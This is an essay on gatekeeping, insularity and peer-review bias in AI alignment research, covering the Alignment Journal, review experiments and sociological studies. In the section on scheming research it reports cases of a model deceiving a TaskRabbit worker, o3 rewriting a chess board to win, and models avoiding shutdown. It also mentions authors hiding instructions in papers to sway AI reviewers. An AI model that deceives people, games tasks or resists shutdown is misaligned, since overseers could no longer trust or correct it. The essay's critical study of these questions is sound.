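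They considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, because a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. But if the journal received 1,000 submissions, like the imaginary funder, reviewing them all would cost $3 million, which is far too expensive. Paying reviewers improves the review only of papers that have already passed the editors, so unknown authors still depend on the editors' first look.

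Independent researchers could benefit more from the Alignment Journal as reviewers than as authors. The journal pays reviewers, and independent researchers can usually accept the money, unlike most government researchers and some foreign students in the United States. It also lists papers that have passed the editors' first check, and anyone can volunteer to review one. Editors assess volunteers' research expertise as they would anyone else's. If accepted, an unknown researcher can earn several hundred dollars and sign a public abstract, a smaller contribution that has guaranteed readers and shows how well the reviewer understands the subject.

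The Alignment Journal seems to need more reviewers. On 22 October 2026 its home page listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. According to the page, the journal pays reviewers and adds a bonus for finishing early, though it had always planned to adjust the exact rates.

### What the editors will accept

At first, the Alignment Journal invited selected authors to submit, and anyone else with a suitable manuscript had to email for an invitation. This probably favoured authors the editors already knew, but the invitation-only period was short. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

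The Alignment Journal's editors have three main criteria. A paper must be correct, must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. None of these requires a degree or an affiliation. The paper's main claim should also still matter if a particular model or dataset disappears. A theorem would qualify, and so would a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong".

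That phrase is probably the one in the rules that helps lay contributors most. They can submit an argument without experiments or mathematics, but it must make a claim that a critic could refute. Many of the rejected writers on LessWrong had not made such a claim. The editors also want more negative results, such as counterexamples, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to turn an idea into mathematics, if the author can explain why they failed. As in the Alignment Research Center's contest, a counterexample counts no matter who finds it.

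The journal's list of desk rejections, meaning papers that an editor refuses without sending them to reviewers, is long. It includes:

- findings about the inside of a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what a model can or tends to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that mainly present a benchmark or dataset
- training techniques that authors justify mainly by performance
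- attacks on models, or defences against them, that don't engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys that don't connect their sources in any depth

These rules exclude work by both insiders and outsiders. John Wentworth's *The Plan* and MadHatter's agenda would probably be rejected as research agendas. funnyfranco's essay on competition would probably be rejected as a position essay unless funnyfranco could state exact conditions under which competition makes alignment impossible and show that they do. By contrast, the *Call for Papers* from AIJ, an established artificial intelligence journal, invites position papers and short research notes.

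The rule on attacks may matter most to newcomers. Readers can quickly test a set of prompts that breaks a model's safety training, but the journal will refuse it unless the author connects it to theory. An author who can't make that connection is better off submitting to a conference or posting on a forum.

The editors are also unlikely to review work on ethics, governance or the effects of AI on society for now, because they lack the expertise. This limit won't satisfy academics such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who object that AI safety treats research on bias and privacy as marginal.

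Every submission needs a preprint on arXiv, PsyArXiv or one of three other servers. SocArXiv, which accepted Romano's paper, isn't on the list. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, such as a review that arXiv refuses, but they don't mention one for authors who can't get an endorsement. Those authors could email the editors, who invite questions, but the journal could solve the problem for everyone by letting authors post a paper on any public website until it passes the first check.

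The preprint must also carry the authors' names. The managing editors thought it hopeless to hide names from reviewers, because preprints are easy to find and AI can often guess who wrote a paper. AI probably can identify established researchers with a recognisable style and a series of related papers. It is less likely to identify newcomers, who are the ones that hiding names would help if reviewers tend to favour famous names.

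The Alignment Journal charges no fees and accepts preprints in any format, so authors don't have to learn a template before they know whether their work is good enough. It also plans to let authors use AI freely. Editors may run an AI detector on submissions, since easily identified AI text tends to be poor, but a positive result would only prompt them to look more closely. At LessWrong, the same result could get a newcomer's post rejected automatically. Riedel expects the editors to reject poor submissions by hand at first and to need software later if the number grows.

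They are already developing a tool that finds errors an editor can confirm quickly. If it proves accurate, it may eventually return a flawed paper with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit, so that even an unknown author would learn what was wrong. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI-written review, for under $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated these above human reviews on six of nine measures, including the detection of technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important.

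### Who runs the journal

At least four of the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors hold university posts, at MIT, Stanford, Toronto and University College London. Its advisers include Paul Christiano, Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman, who won the 2026 Fields Medal in mathematics. Academics therefore have much more influence at the journal than at Lightcone Commons. The first year's funding comes from more familiar sources, a pooled fund for AI safety with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

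Vanessa Kosoy, an editor of the Alignment Journal, now helps decide which theoretical work gets expert attention. Oliver Habryka once funded Kosoy's own theory without having studied it closely. Kosoy's role may help researchers who write dense mathematics, because an editor who has had trouble explaining a theory to funders should know that a theory can be hard to understand and still have substance.

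Rejected authors can appeal to the full board, and an adviser can hear complaints about the editors. The public list of papers under review will also show which ones the journal reviewed but never published. A visible rejection could embarrass an author, and is worse for a newcomer with no successes to set beside it. But it would let outsiders check whether any rejected papers later proved valuable, which they can't do with most funders' decisions. However, papers that editors reject at first look never appear on the list, and editors are most likely to wrongly reject unknown authors at that stage.

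A paper accepted by one journal can't be published in another journal or conference. An established researcher risks little by trying a new journal, but a newcomer may be giving it their only strong result before anyone knows how much universities and funders will respect the journal.

### Ten papers and a code of conduct

A paper can meet every formatting rule and still contain claims that nobody else has tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or another team's attempt to break the result. Nine of the ten discussed the limits of their findings, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the standard for openness about code and data.

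This was a pilot for a larger study, and Navaie scored all the papers alone. Navaie calculates that finding no cases in a sample of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. Navaie concludes that independent checks can't be common, which is fair if common means most papers. The full study will cover at least 30 papers, with two people scoring each. If it also finds no cases, the upper limit will fall to about 11%.

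A larger problem with the measure is that a paper reporting a new result usually comes out before anyone else has tried to repeat it, so it can't cite a replication. Searching for later papers that tested each claim would be a better method. Navaie also didn't score ordinary machine-learning papers the same way, so the pilot doesn't show that alignment is any worse.

Navaie separately scored eight influential papers, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, from 0 to 2 on eight principles. For independent verification, the published averages are 0.75 for papers on learning from human feedback, 0 for papers on testing models for dangerous behaviour, and 1 for each of the other two groups. A score of 1 means that the researchers checked their own work thoroughly without having outsiders check it. Navaie's summary that this principle scored near zero in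 every group therefore understates the results, though no paper scored a 2. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie on 83% of the scores.

Navaie proposes the eight principles as a code that journals, funders and laboratories could adopt. Researchers would:

1. release their plans, code and data, or explain what they are withholding and why
2. report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest
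3. make their claims no stronger than their evidence
4. get an independent team to repeat or attack any major safety result
5. keep data and models available in permanent, labelled versions
6. invite organised criticism and publish it
7. keep a list of what they don't know, with estimates of the remaining risk
8. separate speculation from fact, and explain which decisions their results can support

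The code could protect outsiders because scorers may use only the paper and the material it links to, and may not assume that researchers did something properly because they have a good reputation. A famous laboratory would lose marks if it kept its data secret without explaining why, and an unknown author who released everything would gain them. Navaie hopes that this openness will also make it easier for independent people to examine and add to alignment research.

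But complying with the code takes time and money. Navaie admits that it could entrench organisations that already have computing power, evaluators and access to private models. An independent researcher may be able to publish code and data at little cost, but can't easily persuade another team to spend weeks attacking the result. MadHatter had trouble getting people to read a single post. A company can pay for an outside test, and its paper will then score better than an equally sound paper by someone who couldn't afford one.

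Navaie tries to limit this burden by asking less of early work. Anyone publishing an exploratory paper need only label their guesses, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Readers asked MadHatter for much the same things, which take almost no effort to provide. Navaie requires independent replication or attack when an author claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe. Lay contributors who announce a complete solution to alignment would face that requirement immediately, but could avoid it by presenting the same idea as a conjecture.

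Navaie also wants funders to spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute important claims, and to offer computing credits to outside checkers. That share of Coefficient Giving's $40 million call for technical research would have been $2 million to $4 million. Such funding could help outsiders more than the code itself, because a person who finds a real error in a famous paper doesn't need a reputation to prove it. But the money would go to teams with "credible" plans, and funders that judged credibility by track record would exclude outsiders again.

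Navaie proposes a lottery to choose which major safety claims other teams must test. The author's name would not affect the draw, so an unknown researcher's claim would have the same chance of a serious examination as a laboratory's. But the editors or funders who ran the lottery would first have to admit the paper.

Nobody has yet shown that papers that follow the code are more often correct. Navaie plans to compare similar papers that do and don't follow it. A journal, funder or laboratory would then try the code on one group of projects while another group works under the existing rules. That trial could also record how many authors in each group lacked institutional backing, and whether the extra requirements made them less likely to submit.

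## Interviews and fieldwork on the field's insularity

Navaie counted how many alignment papers cited an outside check, but a count can't show why so few researchers seek one. Other people have interviewed researchers or studied the places where they meet, publish and hire.

### A sociological study of the field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) studied how the field recruits people and spreads its ideas. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people worried about human extinction have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They base this on an analysis of web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

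One account begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student finds the field's forums, decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. One community provides the student's friends, career advice and reading, so the student would rarely have to defend its ideas to anyone outside it.

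Prize competitions are open to people outside the field and can also help them become part of it. The networking retreat for winners of the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge probably did this.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the work began at Princeton in 2022. The team started with the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaker backed by FTX's founder, to find out who worked on AI safety. Many of the people they found had studied computing, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books.

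Starting from a grantmaker is a good way to find a network, but it may exaggerate how united the field is, because researchers who never wanted that funder's money are harder to find this way. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the neighbouring AI ethics community in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields.

Ahmed is a critical observer. She called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and thought that universities and companies had fallen for hype. The special issue that carried the article was also critical. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes its argument that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

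When someone shared the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the first commenter found them hard to read and couldn't identify the main point. Another suggested reformatting such abstracts, and neither discussed whether the argument was right. Two comments are weak evidence, but lay contributors describe much the same reception.

### Why people hire their contacts

The magazine Transformer interviewed several people who run safety organisations, two academics and at least one former OpenAI employee for its article. The magazine's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the work the article describes. This gives the magazine a reason to be lenient towards the field, which makes its criticisms more credible than its reassurances.

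Alex Altair, an independent researcher, had recently vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail. He told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from scratch.

A team can favour people it knows without being prejudiced against strangers, because acquaintances take less time to vet. Suppose, for illustration, that vetting takes ten hours for a stranger and one for an acquaintance, and the team has 20 hours. It can vet two strangers or 20 acquaintances. Even if one stranger in five is suitable and only one acquaintance in ten, the team can expect to find two suitable acquaintances, compared with 0.4 suitable strangers. The advantage lasts until the team runs out of acquaintances, which takes longer in a city where people in the field socialise together.

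Transformer also describes how jobs, money and private lives overlap. METR has hired people from the AI companies whose models it tests and from organisations close to effective altruist donors, including Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When the article appeared, Christiano was running safety at a US government AI centre. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

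These ties could affect who gets money or a favourable evaluation, but the article doesn't identify any decision they changed. Its sources thought people generally handled the conflicts in good faith. Academics also marry each other and review their friends' work, but Transformer argues that AI safety is worse because its funders and researchers live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, where they can mistake agreement among friends for evidence.

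### Why researchers skip peer review

In 2023, David Krueger, the AI professor who recalled how long academics had dismissed alignment, wrote on LessWrong about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they tended to give him three reasons:

1. They already work with everyone they want to talk to.
2. They don't know how to write machine-learning papers.
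3. They are too busy, and nobody wants to do it.

People who gave the first reason were being insular, since they assumed that no stranger could improve the work. The second reason complicates the criticism that the field demands academic formats. These people were working in AI safety without having learnt to write a standard paper, presumably because their colleagues already trusted them.

Krueger's list doesn't include speed, a reason that people in Transformer's interviews relied on heavily. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn made a similar point about the months a conference takes. Speed is a good reason to publish before review but a weaker reason never to submit, because an author can post a preprint now and answer the reviewers three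 months later with some extra work.

A stronger defence is that conference review is often bad. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML added a long statement to its ethics page condemning this, and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said researchers also have less reason to submit when their influence depends mainly on likes on Twitter.

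A commenter under *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post on making alignment work easier for academics to use, denied that academics ignore blog posts. Many peer-reviewed papers come with a post for a wider audience, and the commenter thought posts could also convey technical detail well to specialists.

*Against EA Community Received Wisdom* defends peer review on the grounds that almost every academic discipline has adopted it and governments rely on it whenever they can. A young community should therefore hesitate to assume that comments and votes work better. This argument is a reasonable starting point, though machine learning may be one of the subjects where peer review works worst.

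Readers of the Transformer article replied that much of the criticism was out of date. One said it had overlooked that most MATS participants now publish at a main conference, and also pointed to UK AISI's efforts to involve traditional academics. Another doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular.

Some insiders disagreed with the article, but a reader who runs a training programme thought the field had a "start-up mindset" and spent too little time checking its assumptions. A former OpenAI researcher described a different failure of review, telling Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Outside reviewers couldn't fix that alone, because they would never see the papers the company held back.

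### Two groups study the same models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes in detail how academics and safety researchers worked on the same problem without knowing it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside an AI model, as a programmer might reconstruct a program's source code. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 for work on image models. His approach was new for those models, because the dominant method for explaining them at the time highlighted which pixels had influenced the answer.

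In 2021, this work moved to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle language, had been studying how such models work internally since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. But until mid-2023, the safety researchers mostly shared their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many academics didn't know about the safety researchers' work. The safety researchers may have seen no academics on the forums and concluded that none were interested.

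Slow publication can't explain this separation, since posting a paper on arXiv takes days. Some alignment researchers opposed publication because they feared it would help people build dangerous AI. That fear could justify keeping their own results private, but not overlooking what others had already published.

Academics complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. One example is the probe, a small program trained to read information, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal activity. Early probes often appeared to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model, so they were measuring the wrong thing. Academics responded by adding comparisons and simplifying the probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many of the same criticisms apply to newer methods from the safety community, but popular guides for newcomers often begin their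 reading in 2021 or 2022, after much of the debate about probes.

Neel Nanda's popular guide also misattributed activation patching, a method that changes part of a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. The guide credited a 2022 paper, but other researchers had applied the method to neural networks in 2020. An established academic can recover from such a mistake, but an unknown author could lose their only claim to attention.

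Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older academic community, and much of their evidence of frustration comes from their colleagues' posts. But they discussed the paper with both Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making the subject popular. They also report that the gap between the groups was narrowing by 2024, as safety researchers had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences, though seldom at specialised NLP venues. Academia had contributed to the divide, because a rule on preprints at the main NLP conferences, since relaxed, had helped deter safety researchers from publishing there.

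### Chimpanzees and scheming models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A scheming AI secretly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned to use 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her researchers, who had raised her like a child, wrote down the most impressive moments without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated a request for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published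 his results.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming makes similar mistakes. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. For example, people often cite a report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived the worker about being an AI. A researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

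In another experiment, researchers counted a model as hacking a chess game if it made an unexpected move, which might just have been a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues accepted the stronger finding, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

They also suggested a control for experiments in which a model gets conflicting instructions and sometimes avoids being shut down. Researchers could give the model the same kind of conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its behavior were just as inconsistent, the original result might show only that models handle contradictory instructions badly.

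Summerfield and colleagues partly blame the community for the weaknesses they found in research on AI scheming. They describe a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors who expect AGI soon and so risk groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers they reviewed as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review. Both the weaknesses and the lack of peer review fit the academics' complaint.

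The evidence is limited because Summerfield and colleagues chose which papers to discuss, some of them only months old, and their review covers only work available by July 2025. They did not argue that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models. They praised the field's high standards for releasing data and code, which let a sceptic with no contacts repeat many of the experiments.

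The comparison with ape research also reflects less well on universities than it first appears to. Terrace worked at a university and had at first hoped that Nim would act as an interpreter for wild chimpanzees. He corrected the field from the inside, after he began keeping complete records. Summerfield and colleagues are also close to the field they criticize, since they wrote their paper at UK AISI, which funds alignment research. Both cases suggest that a critic's methods matter more than whether the critic is an academic or an outsider.

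### Surveys of researchers

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. The company, which also does alignment research, recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Nobody knows how many researchers saw the posts and ignored them, so the survey has no meaningful response rate. The survey probably also missed academics who avoid the forums.

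Respondents to AE Studio's survey generally doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches to alignment or was on track to succeed. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing models, and least about theory. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer work that offers measurable, prestigious progress in the short term, much as Wei Dai feared. But the company itself favours neglected approaches, and its survey didn't test this explanation.

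The survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' answers. They predicted fairly accurately which research directions others would favour, as one might expect in a close community. But they wrongly thought that most colleagues expected AGI within five years, and that colleagues considered safety research incompatible with making AI more capable. Members of a small community can therefore hold varied opinions while each imagines that the others agree with one another. Someone who believes they are the only doubter is less likely to speak up, and may also be more likely to reject a newcomer's doubts as foreign to the group.

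For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, contacting attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior post. About 71% of those surveyed worked in academia, and about two thirds had a doctorate or were completing one.

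Technical researchers in this group valued studies with human participants less than other researchers did, and collaborated less often with people from other disciplines. Academics can evidently form insular groups too, where the choice of method matters more than a degree. One technical interviewee complained that colleagues were obsessed with single scores on arbitrary scales.

Neglecting other methods can cause practical problems. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, which built tools to explain models' decisions because researchers assumed that explanations would help people work with AI. Later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on AI too much and decide worse. A lack of time, money and people to study held the interviewees back from such experiments more than disciplinary prejudice did. The interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably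 more interested in human research than most researchers.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that included a question about the field's mistakes. An automatic summary on the EA Forum lists insularity and a lack of independent thought among the answers. The summary doesn't give the number of people who mentioned them, and the interviewees weren't a representative sample, but the answers suggest that at least some insiders share the academics' complaint.

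### Personal trust and degrees

Both a degree and a friend's recommendation give a busy evaluator a reason to skip part of a full assessment, so a field can be insular and still rely on credentials.

The dispute over interpretability shows how the field's insularity can affect professors without contacts. The NLP researchers had degrees, university posts and years of published work, yet the newcomers overlooked them. Many later began to call their own research "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe think they did so to signal that they belonged to the newer community, which offered students and grants. One academic suspected that the term mainly described a researcher's social network.

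This supports the academics' complaint that credentials alone don't bring attention. But the professors could easily call their work mechanistic, and they could offer students the advising they needed. A self-taught outsider who used the same label would not have had that to offer.

Experience from other professions may not transfer easily. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Part of the difficulty may be that the subject is new and changes quickly.

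Even people who already know the community may have to learn its habits. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of vignettes from the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a writer called Adrian who develops ideas through free association, parables and anecdotes. Before posting on LessWrong, he restructures the text and adds citations, partly to hide how he arrived at the ideas. The vignette illustrates how a format can work as a credential, though it isn't data. Readers trust the familiar kind of argument more, although the thinking behind it hasn't changed.

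However, relying on personal trust excludes different people than requiring degrees does. A degree takes years and often a lot of money to earn, but a stranger on another continent can check it in minutes. A recommendation is easy to get for someone who has worked with the right people, and it may be better informed than a certificate. But it is hard to get for people outside the Bay Area or London, and it means little to an evaluator who doesn't know the person giving it.

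The balance between them probably depends on the field's size. When only a few dozen people worked on alignment, an evaluator could know most of them. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Nobody can know that many applicants personally, so as the field grows, people will probably find it harder to succeed through friendship alone.

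## Experiments on how reviewers treat names, novelty and prestige

Researchers can test whether a famous name raises the marks of a piece of work by giving different reviewers the same work with different names on it. Interviews can't show this, because a researcher who favours a friend's paper may sincerely think it is better. Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind on AI safety work, so the evidence comes from other fields.

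The closest thing to such an experiment within AI safety is a small exercise with grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine of the funder's grants by two methods, giving a range they were 90% sure of each time. In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion the group mostly agreed, but Sempere considered this only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also have produced the agreement.

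The participants all knew who had received the money, so the exercise can't show whether names affected their estimates. But the estimates were unstable enough that names could easily have influenced them, and the participants had four years of hindsight that a grantmaker lacks.

### The same paper under different names

The clearest result comes from finance. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university. The team kept the paper offline so that reviewers couldn't look it up, and a journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it.

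In the main comparison, the invitation to reviewers did not name an author. Those who agreed to review the paper then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

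Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate. So a funder who promises to ignore the name and judge the content may not be able to.

This was a single paper, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case. The gap between a well-known alignment researcher and a newcomer is presumably smaller.

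Other reviewers learnt the author's name from the invitation. About 39% of those who replied agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. But the reviewers who agreed knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it more kindly, and it no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous version. Volunteers at the Alignment Journal also know whose paper they are offering to review, so an unknown author there may wait longer for reviewers but get more sympathetic ones.

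*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company such as Google. If a paper had a 25% chance of a favourable review with the names hidden, showing them would raise that to about 35% for a paper with a famous author and 41% for one from a top company.

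Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous only if they had published at least 100 papers, three or more of them at earlier editions of the same conference, so the measure partly captured standing within one community. That is what the academics complain about in AI safety. By contrast, papers written mainly by academics had no detectable advantage, so a professor unknown to the reviewers might gain little from being a professor, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage.

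*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* reports a similar pattern across 71 computer science conferences. People new to a conference had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. This wasn't an experiment, and conferences that show names may differ in other ways.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that the method Tomkins and colleagues used can find bias where there is none. To separate fame from quality, the method estimated each paper's quality from the scores of the two reviewers who couldn't see names, but those scores were only weakly correlated (0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, such rough estimates miss some of the difference in quality, and the analysis attributes the rest to fame. In simulations without any bias, the method could still find it half the time or more.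 Stelmakh and colleagues didn't claim that the original result was wrong. The finance experiment avoids the problem because everyone reviewed the same paper.

Some experiments find almost no bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts labelled as coming from more or less prestigious universities. The average effect on a 16-point scale was probably smaller than 0.3 points in either direction. However, the labels named institutions, not famous people, and the ratings had no consequences. Everyone was also asked to read the abstract, so the experiment couldn't test whether scientists dismiss work from obscure institutions unread, which is the outsiders' main complaint.

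### What hiding names achieves

ICLR, the machine-learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions from before and after the change and found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell.

Hiding names could make reviewers less accurate, because names may help them judge a paper's quality. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) gives career stage as an example, since experienced researchers may write better papers. However, papers that ICLR rejected when names were visible later received more citations than papers it rejected once names were hidden, so reviewers may have become better at recognising weak work. Other things may also have changed at ICLR between those years.

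A private funder's trial is more relevant to AI safety grants. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren et al.) studied the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which in 2020 told applicants for its young investigator award to leave their names and institutions out of their first proposal. The advantage of applicants from prestigious institutions shrank. AI safety's open calls also reject most applicants at the first stage, and a funder could copy this rule at almost no cost.

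Even if names are hidden from reviewers, whoever makes the final decision still needs to be watched. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) looked at ICLR papers with similar scores and traced a gap between groups of authors to the decision made after review, not to the reviewers' scores. An editor or grantmaker who knows the names can reintroduce a preference that hiding them from reviewers was meant to prevent.

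### How often reviewers disagree

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much luck affects its decisions by having two committees judge the same papers separately. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers and report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed about 23%.

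These figures sound modest because both committees rejected most of the papers. In 2021 each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 77% if they had chosen at random. A paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other.

Luck matters more when selection is stricter. If NeurIPS had accepted about a third of the papers, each committee would have rejected 43% of the other's choices. If it had accepted only the 3% that the committees chose to highlight, each would have rejected 89%. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, so many strong applicants probably miss out by chance. The comparison with NeurIPS is rough because the committees chose the top papers partly for their broad appeal, which is especially subjective.

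After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores did go on to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. MATS's analyst reached much the same conclusion about selectors, using data with the same weakness of covering only those who had already passed.

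This much disagreement makes individual rejections hard to interpret. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study in which Peters and Ceci took 12 published papers by researchers at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and obscure institutions. Three were recognised. Reviewers and editors rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under prestigious names for comparison, and NeurIPS committees reject half of each other's choices even with the names hidden, so what looks like prejudice may partly be ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

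### Novel proposals and expert evaluators

Hiding applicants' names doesn't help a proposal if the evaluator dislikes the idea. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with an American medical school that was awarding grants for endocrine disease research. They randomly assigned each of 142 evaluators 15 of the 150 anonymous proposals. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower.

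Critics of gatekeeping would expect the lower scores for highly novel proposals, but those scores don't show that the evaluators were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't make a proposal more novel while keeping everything else the same, and they admit that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average.

Boudreau and colleagues have stronger evidence on expertise, because they assigned the evaluators at random. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, with differences of up to about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults. Outsiders who ask for a full reading by the right specialist may therefore get a harsher review than a non-specialist would give.

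This creates a problem for funds that average scores and compare them with a fixed threshold, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. A proposal on a subject the managers know well may face a higher standard than an equally good one on a subject they don't. When Boudreau and colleagues simulated a ranking based on the closest experts, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average. They also thought experts' rankings were more informative than the averages of larger, less expert groups. A fund could ask each manager to rank the proposals in one subject, so that a specialist's generally harsh scoring wouldn't cause all of them to be rejected.

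### Narrow misses and lotteries

An early grant refusal can affect a career for years, even when luck decided it. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gave €250,000 grants to recent PhDs strictly in order of their scores. They compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, whose scores were almost the same.

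Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in further grants, more than twice as much as the narrow losers. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. The first grant had made no detectable difference to publications or citations, so later committees don't seem to have been rewarding better results. They may have been impressed by the grant itself, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

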